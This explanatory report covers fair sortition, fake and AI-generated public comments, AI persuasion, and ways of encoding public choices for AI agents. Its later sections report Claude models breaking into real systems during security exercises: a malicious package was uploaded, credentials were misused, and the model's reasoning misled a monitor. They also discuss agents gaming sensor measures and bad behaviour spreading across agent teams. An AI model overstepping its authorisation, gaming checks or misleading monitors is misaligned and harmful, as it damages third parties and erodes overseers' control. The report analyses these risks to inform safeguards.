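That algorithm has a serious drawback, which is that it often gives many volunteers no chance at all. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which makes the following sum as small as possible:

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

If the average chance is 10%, a lottery with chances between 2% and 40% scores 4 + 5 = 9, and one with chances between 5% and 20% scores 2 + 2 = 4, so Goldilocks selects the second. In seven of nine real assemblies, the highest and lowest chances under Goldilocks were both within 10% of the best possible. In four of the nine, however, the quotas were so tight that someone was certain of a seat under every method.

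Organisers have seen people lie in this way, but the evidence about how they do it is anecdotal. They seem to act alone, and tend to claim membership of marginalised groups with few volunteers, especially when this is hard to check. Organisers can ask for proof of age or address, but people can't prove how worried they are about the climate. A quota for opinions corrects a bias among volunteers, but also gives people something new to lie about.

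Organisers of lotteries must also guard against bribery and rigging. De Azevedo and Gölz's maximally random method makes the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so a briber can't tell in advance whom to approach. It gives no protection once members know they have seats. Organisers can show that they haven't rigged the draw by publishing an anonymised list of, say, 1,000 numbered panels and drawing a number in public. Each volunteer can work out her chance of selection by counting the panels she is on.

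### Comments from people who never wrote them

Outsiders can manipulate an online consultation much more easily than a lottery. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking websites or charging more for faster access to them. It received more than 22 million comments, of which New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million to be fake, according to Arbel (2021). The attorney general also found that a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments in favour of repeal, and traced about 7.7 million comments against repeal to one college student. People whose names were used without their consent could do little except post another comment.

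Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on the US government's rulemaking website without generative AI or even fake comments. Anyone who attached a file could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

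The number of comments should matter less than it does. American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, as Marcum and Paine point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). It focuses on the substance of the arguments. But large numbers make news, and board members may treat them as a measure of public opinion.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's main air quality agency voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually gets a handful of comments on a proposal, but it received more than 20,000 emails against this one through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency contacted about 175 of the senders to ask whether they had sent a comment. Three of the five who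 answered said they had not.

The headline of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is stronger than this evidence supports. CiviClick hasn't explained how it used AI, and its chief executive says the campaign contacted more than half a million people to get its messages. About 250 people joined the board's meeting online or in person, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. Even if the five people who answered were typical, a result of three out of five means that anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the senders could have known nothing about their emails.

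CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 Californian officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and a similar one. The letter came from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the fees, so the allegations still need an independent check. Planning Magazine describes a harder case in Britain, where a service reportedly takes a resident's objection to housing and sends it to every project under review. The resident is real and agrees with the message, but a planning officer could receive hundreds of objections from someone who has not read any of the plans.

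California has since passed SB 1159, which GovBuddy (2026) lists as signed and filed on September 30, 2026. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, explains that words such as "person" and "member of the public" in certain transparency laws would not include AI systems. An agency could then ignore a comment that an AI agent submits on its own behalf. This does little about emails sent in the names of real residents. Agencies also should not ignore people simply because they get help from AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) says such help makes it easier for people to take part.

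### Persuasion by AI

An outsider who can't vote may still change the minds of people who can. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk to an AI model that argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. They also had a large effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which is closer to a vote on public projects than a candidate election is. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false.

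*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to argue in a particular way made it up to 27% more persuasive. Using a bigger model or tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

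Participants in these experiments had agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign first has to get people to listen. But many residents will start the conversation themselves by asking an AI assistant how to vote. They may know almost nothing about the projects, and the company that hopes to run the tutoring service might also supply the assistant.

It is fine for an AI system to change someone's mind by telling her that a wall would flood the town downstream, if that's true. The region should worry about false claims and hidden interests. For each project, it could publish a page that both supporters and opponents have checked, and it could require any assistant it pays for to use these pages and disclose its supplier. The region can't impose these requirements on the assistants that residents already use.

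### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it limits | Cost in privacy | Cost in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | Fake and duplicate voters | High with identity documents, lower with codes sent by post | Loses people without documents or a stable address |
| Audit of a random sample | Fakes that nobody has noticed | Staff contact some participants | Small, unless people dislike being checked |
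| Random invitations | Flooding and mobilisation | Organisers need a list of addresses | Very high, because most people can't take part |
| Spending limits | Expensive campaigns | Campaigns have to open their accounts | Some, because campaigns bring out voters |
| Disclosure | Hidden sponsors and hidden use of AI | Donors lose their anonymity | May put off people who need AI to write |

Proof of personhood means evidence that each participant is a different human being. A passport check can provide this evidence, but it would exclude many of the 12-year-olds and noncitizens who are allowed to vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some planners prefer to ask only for a postcode, which deters fewer people but hardly stops cheating, since a program can look up postcodes. In more elaborate systems, an organisation checks each person's identity once and then issues an anonymous credential. These systems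 protect privacy as long as people can trust the organisation, but participants can still sell their credentials or let AI agents use them.

Audits can work with small samples. If 5% of ballots are fake, checking 60 at random will find at least one about 95% of the time. Getting people to reply is harder. About 170 of the 175 messages the Californian agency sent went unanswered. When people vote, organisers could tell them that they may be contacted and ask how they would like to be reached. Some audits need no personal data at all. Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed federal rules and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. One technical order for a single aircraft model was listed as having received 656,575 comments, but only four were posted. They couldn't prove that someone had inflated the number, but they had no other explanation.

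Outsiders gain nothing by inventing residents if organisers randomly choose whom to invite. A region that wants an open vote could also survey a random sample and investigate if the two results are far apart. The results could also differ without fraud, because people who choose to vote usually care more about the projects than those who don't.

Spending limits will probably become less useful as AI makes campaigns cheaper. If 20,000 different letters cost almost nothing to write, a campaign can stay under any reasonable limit. Requiring campaigns to disclose their sponsors should remain more useful. The consultant behind the Californian campaign didn't answer questions about who paid for it, and board members had good reason to want to know before they voted. Disclosure of AI use is less informative, because it puts a resident who needed help with her English in the same category as a company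 that wrote thousands of letters.

The region needs stricter protection for ballots than for comments. Ballots decide how it spends 100 million, so it should post each eligible voter a single-use code and let people without an address collect theirs from an office. It can accept comments from anyone without identity checks if officials read them for their arguments and never publish or cite the number received. A comment that points out a real flaw in the flood wall is useful even if it comes from a fake resident, and sending it 20,000 times would add nothing to the argument.

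## Writing the public's decision as instructions for AI systems

Suppose the region has counted its votes with equal shares and the river restoration is among the winners. The project now has a budget of 25 million, and the ballot described it as "restore the river". AI agents will do much of the planning, and somebody has to tell them what those words mean. The developer's training will also have given the agents general rules and habits that the region's voters had no part in choosing.

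An instruction for one project is different from a rule for how a model behaves everywhere. The region has every right to forbid its agents to raise the water level in the town downstream, and a developer's general rules can't cover one particular river. But whether the same model may write campaign speeches affects everyone who uses it, so 100 voters in one region have a weak claim to decide that.

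There are four main ways to encode a public choice. People can write a mandate for one project. A developer can put public input into its model specification or train a model on many people's judgements. Researchers can also calculate a course of action from what each person wants.

### A mandate for the river

The simplest mandate would give the agents a number to reach. Fish need oxygen, which is cheap to measure, so the region might ask for at least 8 milligrams per litre at six fixed sensors. The agents could reach this number by pumping air into the water just upstream of each sensor. That would cost far less than stopping the pollution but leave the water between the sensors as bad as before.

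The measure can mislead even if nobody exploits it. Algae release oxygen in sunlight and use it up at night, so in a river full of algae, oxygen readings can be excellent at noon and the fish can still suffocate before dawn. Cold water also holds more oxygen than warm water, so the readings would tend to improve every winter whatever the agents did.

A better mandate would have several parts.

| Part | What the region could write |
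|---|---|
| Goal | Native fish and insects live along the whole stretch again, and people can swim there without falling ill |
| Measures | Fish and insect counts at places that an independent ecologist picks at random each season, oxygen by day and night, and bacteria in summer |
| Budget | 25 million in total, including 3 million for ten years of upkeep |
| Forbidden means | Making floods worse in the town downstream, moving the pollution to another river, or treating the water only near sensors |
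| Stopping conditions | Pause and ask before removing a weir or doing anything else that is hard to undo, and stop if fish counts fall two years running |
| Power to amend | A panel of residents can change the measures after public notice, but only a new vote can change the goal or the budget |

The agents can't prepare a site for inspection if they don't know where the ecologist will go. But extra measures cost money, and they can conflict with each other. A gravel bed where fish spawn may be where people want to swim, so the mandate also has to make clear which matters more.

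Stopping conditions also take up people's time. If the agents make 200 decisions a day and have to ask about one in ten, someone has to answer 20 questions a day, which cancels much of the saving in expert time. So it makes sense to require permission mainly for steps that are hard to reverse.

The power to amend the mandate matters because the agents will find things nobody expected, such as poisonous mud behind a weir. Without it, the agents will have to carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. But if the officials in charge can amend the mandate alone, they can redefine success whenever the work goes badly.

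If officials write the mandate after the vote, the 25 people whose shares paid for the restoration may get only some air pumps. The region could instead print a one-page draft for each project with the ballot, since AI makes writing five drafts almost as easy as writing one. It could also ask an AI agent for the cheapest plans that would satisfy each draft. If the agent suggests the pumps, residents can fix the wording before they vote.

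No mandate covers everything, so the agents will sometimes fall back on their developer's rules. OpenAI, for example, explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models should weigh finishing a task against avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises. OpenAI's rules also limit what a mandate can demand. Its "chain of command" gives each instruction a level of authority, and its hard safety rules rank above anything a customer writes. The agents in the region's drug programme could therefore refuse to analyse a dangerous compound, however many people had voted for the programme. The region should check for such limits before it sets the budget.

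### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write general rules for a model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method that starts with a written list of principles, called the constitution. An AI model compares pairs of draft answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely.

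For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography, screening out people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants generally had to vote on 30 before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

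The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. An AI agent with an email account can, so removing that statement, which looked like a technical decision in 2023, would now settle a contested question.

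To choose among the 275, the researchers didn't simply count votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be

0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

The cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would fail even though about 83% of all participants agreed with it. The researchers, not the public, set the cut-off. Anthropic's own constitution had 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, to make the training comparable.

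*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is slightly unfair, since either group could block a statement the other liked. But neither could get a principle of its own adopted, and a minority too small to form one of the two groups couldn't even block one.

Three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. They reworded the results to suit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched ideas in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than bad.

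The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

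These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but they don't show that the model did what the public asked. None of the tests measured how well it followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open for models trained this way. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so a participant who voted for both free speech and avoiding harm had no say in which took priority.

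### What OpenAI did with public disagreement

Few people would read all of OpenAI's long specification, the Model Spec, in order to comment on it, so the company surveyed people about examples instead. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes the survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

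An AI system called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The Ranker's earlier training had included data related to human preferences, so the agreement may be partly due to that training rather than to the Spec. The biggest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

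OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and tested which ones brought the Ranker's rankings closer to people's. In the manual version, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. The manual version would not work for a million people, however, because no researcher could read that many responses.

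OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with the proposals. They adopted a proposal to clarify that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular people or groups, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of mass targeted persuasion. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until after more research and product work.

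OpenAI's refusal on tailored political content is easy to defend, because someone who judges a single persuasive message can't see what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them, each adapted to its reader. OpenAI also gave its reasons, as East Belgium's parliament must when it rejects an assembly's recommendation. But voters can replace a parliament, whereas the people in OpenAI's survey had no power over its reviewers. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

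A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published contested prompts together with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Scores based on these criteria could predict how other people would rank answers. A reader who disagrees with a ranking can at least see which criterion produced it.

### Written rules and judgement

In March 2026 OpenAI explained that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI also argued that even very capable models need written rules, because intelligence alone can't settle a conflict between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people outside the company would have nothing specific to debate.

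But OpenAI doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters. It thinks as AI systems act more independently, trust in them will depend increasingly on broader skills, such as communicating uncertainty, avoiding bad surprises and keeping track of what people want over time. The Spec already leaves some room for judgement, since agents are expected to fill in details missing from their instructions.

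An agent that understands why people want the river restored should deal better with the poisonous mud than one that only has a list of rules. But anyone can check whether an agent kept to a spending limit of 25 million, while reasonable people will disagree about whether it used good judgement. Research summarised in *C3AI* found a similar trade-off in training. A few general principles about what is good for humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave developers finer control.

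### Training on many people's judgements

A model can also learn from people's judgements without written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores.

This works well when people mostly agree. When they don't, the training has to combine their views somehow, so it acts as a voting rule that the developer may never have consciously chosen. Bachmann and colleagues note that the people who label a system's training data are typically not the people it affects, so the training may also combine the wrong people's views.

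Suppose 100 parents compare two styles for the region's AI tutor and score how strongly they prefer one over the other. Style A corrects every mistake, and style B corrects only the most important one. Sixty parents prefer A by 1 point. The other 40 prefer B by 10 points, because their children give up when a tutor criticises everything. A majority vote favours A by 60 to 40, but adding up the scores favours B by 400 to 60.

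The comparisons record only which style each parent picked. If all 100 reliably pick the one they prefer, A gets 60% of the choices. The standard reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, then looks for scores that satisfy

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

For a 60% chance, A's score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's. The gap would be the same if the 40 parents hardly cared, so the training favours A and discards the ten points.

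The next stage can make A's lead much bigger. In an idealised version of the training, the odds that the main model uses style A are its original odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the model starts out using both styles equally often and β is 5, the odds become about 7.6 to 1, so a 60–40 split among parents becomes an 88–12 split in the tutor's behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers also reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, which makes a 60–40 split indistinguishable from 100–0.

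Choices can partly reflect how strongly people feel if those who hardly care choose less consistently. Suppose the formula above also describes each parent, with strength of preference replacing the gap in scores. A parent who prefers A by 1 point then picks it 73% of the time, while one who prefers B by 10 picks it almost every time. A gets only 44% of the choices, and B wins. But a strong preference still counts for far less than it would if the strengths were added up. If 70 parents preferred A by 1 and 30 preferred B by 10, A would win with 51% of the choices, although adding up the strengths would give B 300 points and A 70.

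Halpern and colleagues explain that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind may not reveal which answer has the higher total, because two populations with different strengths of feeling can produce identical percentages. The possible loss grows as people answer more consistently, because inconsistent answers reveal weak preferences. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help a great deal, at least under some assumptions about how preferences vary. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

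### Bland answers, copies and unanimous votes

With more than two answers, standard training behaves much like the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. If the developer had unlimited comparisons and could give each answer any score, training would rank the answers exactly by Borda score. The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to. This is often sensible, but it can reward bland answers.

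It can also reward adding copies of an option. Suppose someone adds a clumsier version of style B to the tutor comparison. All 100 parents like it less than the original B, but the 40 who prefer B to A also prefer the clumsier version to A. The table shows how often parents prefer the option on the left to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
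| Style A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Style B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Copy of B | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Before the copy was added, A led B 60% to 40%. Now B is ahead, although no parent has changed their mind about A and B. This is a practical problem because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Researchers have designed a training method that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

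A reward model can even contradict a unanimous vote. A real reward model can't set each score independently because it calculates them all from the same internal settings. Settings that fit most of the comparisons may give the wrong order for one pair, even if everybody agrees about that pair. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

Halpern and colleagues also describe an alternative called a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability instead of a score. It picks the probabilities so that, on average, no other mixture of answers would beat it in a majority vote. For Ann, Bilal and Chloe, whose majority votes form a cycle, each of the three projects would get a one-third chance. In the worst case, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee much higher total satisfaction than a maximal lottery. A lottery suits a chatbot that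 answers millions of questions better than a river restoration that the region will carry out only once.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each person's preferences separately and then maximising the total, subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Such a limit could rule out style A, under which each of the 40 parents loses 10 points. The paper's mathematics assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. It also requires one parent's points to mean the same as another's, which is a strong assumption.

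### Aggregating over courses of action

Suppose the 60 parents had answered on a scale ten times as long. Their 1 point would become 10, the totals would be 600 to 400, and style A would win, although no parent's preferences had changed. Economists and philosophers have long doubted that different people's satisfaction can be measured on a single scale.

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the problem by comparing whole policies, which are rules for what an AI system does in each situation. For each person, they ask what share of all possible policies the person likes less than the one under consideration.

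For example, suppose the region's agents have to divide their monitoring time between the upper and lower river. One resident wants all of it spent on the upper river, and another wants all of it spent on the lower. Each prefers an even split to half of the possible splits. If the first resident multiplied the points she gives each split by ten, adding up everyone's points would send all the monitoring time to the upper river, but she would still prefer the even split to half of the possible splits.

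With more situations and actions, the calculation works in the same way. Each policy becomes a point in a space that records how often the system takes each action in each situation. The share of policies that someone likes less is then a share of the volume of that space. Alamdari and colleagues proved that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the alternatives. Suppose three neighbourhoods each want the noisy digging to happen somewhere else. If the agents divide the digging equally, each neighbourhood prefers the result to

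(2/3)² ≈ 44%

of the possible divisions. As the number of neighbourhoods grows, this figure falls towards 37%.

Often a much better policy exists, and the researchers' algorithm looks for the one that makes the lowest share as high as possible. They tested it in a simulation in which an AI system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and some used much bigger numbers than others to describe incidents. The policy with the highest total score almost ignored one person. The researchers' algorithm gave the five nearly equal results. Its Gini index, a measure of inequality on which 0 means that everyone does equally well, was 0.02, compared with 0.44 for the policy with the highest total.

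The method has some serious limits. The simulation had only 243 possible situations, and Alamdari and colleagues think that going beyond thousands of people, situations and actions will require better algorithms. The method also needs a mathematical description of what each person wants. An AI system can sometimes work this out by watching how people act, but few residents have ever restored a river, so there is little behavior to learn from. Each person's share also depends on which policies are possible, so if planners add many terrible ways of doing the work, everyone's share goes up without any benefit to the river.

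The method also ignores differences in how much people have at stake. A resident who finds the digging annoying and one whose house may collapse because of it could both prefer the plan to 44% of the alternatives, and the calculation would treat them as equally satisfied. A region that uses the method would need to put protection against serious harm in the mandate, outside the calculation.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to encode

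The usual argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that society's choices between risky options are consistent in the way economists expect of a rational person, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' satisfaction. The theorem does not determine the weights, which can change the outcome. If the 40 parents' points count for a tenth as much as everyone else's, their 400 points become 40 and style A wins.

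*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the whole approach on practical, political and philosophical grounds. It points out that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may do better with other voting rules in practice. It also argues that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people concerned have negotiated. An AI tutor would then follow the standards of good teaching, however strongly a majority of parents wanted it to humiliate slow pupils.

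Reasons can also be more useful to an agent than preferences. Suppose several people support the river restoration because their children fell ill after swimming. If the cause is one broken sewage pipe, the agents can fix it in the first month, but only if somebody wrote the reason down, since ballots, comparisons and scores don't record it.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. On this view, people in the town downstream have a claim not to be flooded, even if they are few and the region's voters badly want the wall. Huang and colleagues note that Gabriel had earlier argued that developers should look for principles people widely consider fair, since people are unlikely to agree on the true moral theory.

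Even with these alternatives, people still need to count votes. Teachers disagree about what good teaching is, and two fair claims can conflict, as when one family wants quiet and another wants a playground. People then have to decide which reason or claim matters more, often by voting. The region can put reasons in the mandate's goal and claims in its list of forbidden means, and use votes for the trade-offs that remain, such as how much of the bank to leave open for swimmers.

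### What a citizen could check

| Method | What a citizen could read | What she could test | What she would have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | A page or two about one project | Whether the spending and fish counts match it | How the agents handle cases it doesn't cover |
| Model specification | A long public document | The model's answers to her own prompts | How the developer chose among the public's proposals |
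| Training on pooled judgements | The comparisons, if the developer publishes them | The model's answers to her own prompts | How the training weighed one group against another |
| Aggregating over courses of action | The formula and the data, with expert help | Whether a second calculation gives the same result | The description of what she and others want |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of anonymous workers who compare answers. That seems right, but reading a specification doesn't tell a citizen how the model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The text is usually up to three months ahead of the models, and training sometimes teaches them things the company didn't intend.

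Learned voting rules are the hardest to check. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that when developers train a system to respect a condition such as fairness instead of building it in, the system can break the condition without anyone noticing. A recount of the parents' comparisons would confirm that 60 preferred style A, but it wouldn't explain why the tutor used that style 88% of the time.

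A mandate is the easiest to check because it is short, deals with one place and refers to things people can go and see. Even so, two residents, or a resident and an agent, may read the same sentence differently. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its own tests by pairing each prompt with a short note on what a good answer must contain, which another model uses to grade the answer. OpenAI found that grading was more accurate with the notes than with its Model Spec alone, which suggests that even a careful text leaves a good deal to interpretation.

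The region could do the same by attaching twenty awkward cases to the river mandate. In one, fish numbers are rising but bacteria have closed the swimming beach, and there is only enough money left to work on one of the two. Residents would write down what the agents should do in each case. Before work starts, anyone could give the agents the same cases and compare their answers with the residents' answers.

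## Supervising the work and revising the decision

The region has voted for the river restoration, set aside 25 million and written a mandate, but work on the river has not started. Cities that let residents choose projects have often had trouble building them, even small ones such as playgrounds and cycle paths. AI agents could remove some causes of delay, but they also create new ways for the work to go wrong.

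### How many winning projects get built

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced what happened to 571 proposals that residents of three Spanish regions had made to their local governments at least three years earlier. The governments carried out 36% in full, altered or only partly carried out about a third, and dropped the rest. One altered project, for example, ended up in a quite different part of town.

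Proposals from participatory budgeting had an estimated 51% chance of full delivery, compared with 30% for others, probably because the money was already available. Cheap proposals had a 49% chance and expensive ones 24%. If both the governing politicians and the responsible officials fully supported a proposal, its chance was 46%, compared with 17% if they didn't. These figures are a bad sign for the river restoration, which will take a quarter of the budget and has only 25 supporters. Officials who wanted the flood defences can't overturn the vote, but they can delay the restoration by assigning it to their busiest engineer.

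Poland's state audit office, NIK, inspected Kraków's participatory budgeting scheme in 2018. NIK's *Funkcjonowanie budżetów partycypacyjnych* reports that by the end of that November the city had finished 62 of its 67 projects for 2016, 80 of its 90 for 2017, and 39 of its 93 for 2018. The city had therefore completed 90% of the projects from the first two years, but the four unfinished ones that the auditors describe from those years would have cost about 9 million złoty, more than a third of what residents had allocated in the two votes. A practice track for drivers and motorcyclists was waiting for an access road. Nobody bid to build a water playground, and three tenders for a cycle path attracted no bids.

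Costs also changed after the vote. Kraków added 205,000 złoty to a 50,000 złoty project for deckchair areas because even the lowest bid was over budget. In an earlier case, the city signed a 700,000 złoty contract for public Wi-Fi that was supposed to cost 1.5 million. The activist Łukasz Pieczyrak told Radio Kraków that the rest of the money had gone to the city's IT department instead of more transmitters or another residents' project.

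New York's projects have been slower. Four years after the city's first cycle, the news site City Limits reported that winning projects needed one to two years and that some had stalled for much longer. Agencies wouldn't start until they had all the money, and unfinished projects had no legal protection if the council member left office. A Brooklyn newspaper, the Red Hook Star-Revue, found in city data that one district had not yet completed any of the 22 construction projects it had approved since 2013–14, though the paper acknowledged that public construction in New York takes a long time anyway.

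Delays in delivering what people voted for can do more harm than holding no vote. South Dublin's council promises to deliver winning projects within a year, but staff told McDonough (*Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, 2026) that some had taken several years. The staff worried most about the community workers who had persuaded distrustful residents to take part and then had nothing to show them.

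### Who was watching

*Contribution of Participatory Budgeting to provision and management of basic services* reviewed more than 20,000 projects in 20 cities and reported that participatory budgeting projects were cheaper and better maintained. Residents in such schemes often oversee the work as well as choose it. Their oversight may partly explain this, though cities that welcome such oversight may also be better run.

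Residents need information about a project's progress to monitor it. Gotham Gazette noted that New Yorkers could easily find out which projects had won but not how far they had got. McDonough recommends online updates, especially when a project is late. This advice is easy to follow and probably good, since residents who know that no contractor bid to build a playground have less reason to suspect that the council has forgotten it.

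Auditors can see more, but they usually do their work late. In one Polish city, NIK found that staff had failed to check properly whether a project could be finished within a year, as the rules required. The project, which accounted for 12.9% of the estimated cost of all the winners, went on the ballot, won and missed the deadline. Kraków hired outside evaluators after every cycle, and their advice led the city to let people appeal the rejection of proposals. But the city had never included the scheme in its own internal audits.

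Open Government Partnership's *End of Commitment Report* attributes delays in one scheme to technical departments that had to fit the winning projects around their other work. AI agents could draw up the tender documents for these departments, but they couldn't make contractors bid for the work. Agents would also make the work harder to supervise, because neighbours can't see why an agent rejected 39 of 40 plans for a riverbank as easily as they can count the swings in a playground.

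### Agents that go beyond their task

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Researchers reran parts of the case with clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another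 model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A river project would differ greatly from these exercises, in which the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the commercial versions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but it isn't confined to one faulty set-up. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a British government test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In a simulated version of the worst case, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

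The region's agents might practise on a computer model of the river before they operate the real sluice gates. If someone connects the practice version to the real gates by mistake, instructions saying that the river is simulated won't protect anyone. The region should keep the gate controls on a separate system that a person has to unlock. The security exercises also didn't specify which systems the models could touch. The river mandate should list the equipment, accounts and data that the agents may use, and their passwords should work for nothing else.

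The region also shouldn't rely on the agents' explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the actions as causing no real harm. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch such behaviour. Anthropic had been misled in a similar way. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first treated the cases mainly as operational failures. By September, the company had concluded that its claims about what a model believed, based on what the model wrote, were too strong.

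The July account covered only three cases. Anthropic found the fourth while collecting records for an independent investigation by the nonprofit METR. Before anything goes wrong, a public body that hires agents should therefore have a contractual right to pass all the records to an outside investigator.

### Teams of agents

In all four of Anthropic's cases the model worked alone, so they don't show how a team of agents would behave. The river project would probably use a team, and bad behavior could spread from one agent to the rest.

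If ten agents run on the same model and read one another's reports, their agreement that the water is clean may be no better evidence than one agent's report. If an agent discovers that pumping air next to a sensor improves the readings, and the others see that its report passed inspection, they may all start doing it. The agents that check the work should not share messages or memory with those that do it. When the region finds one false report, it should recheck everything the team has done and restart the team without its old records, because correcting a single agent may not be enough.

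### What a developer's safety report is worth

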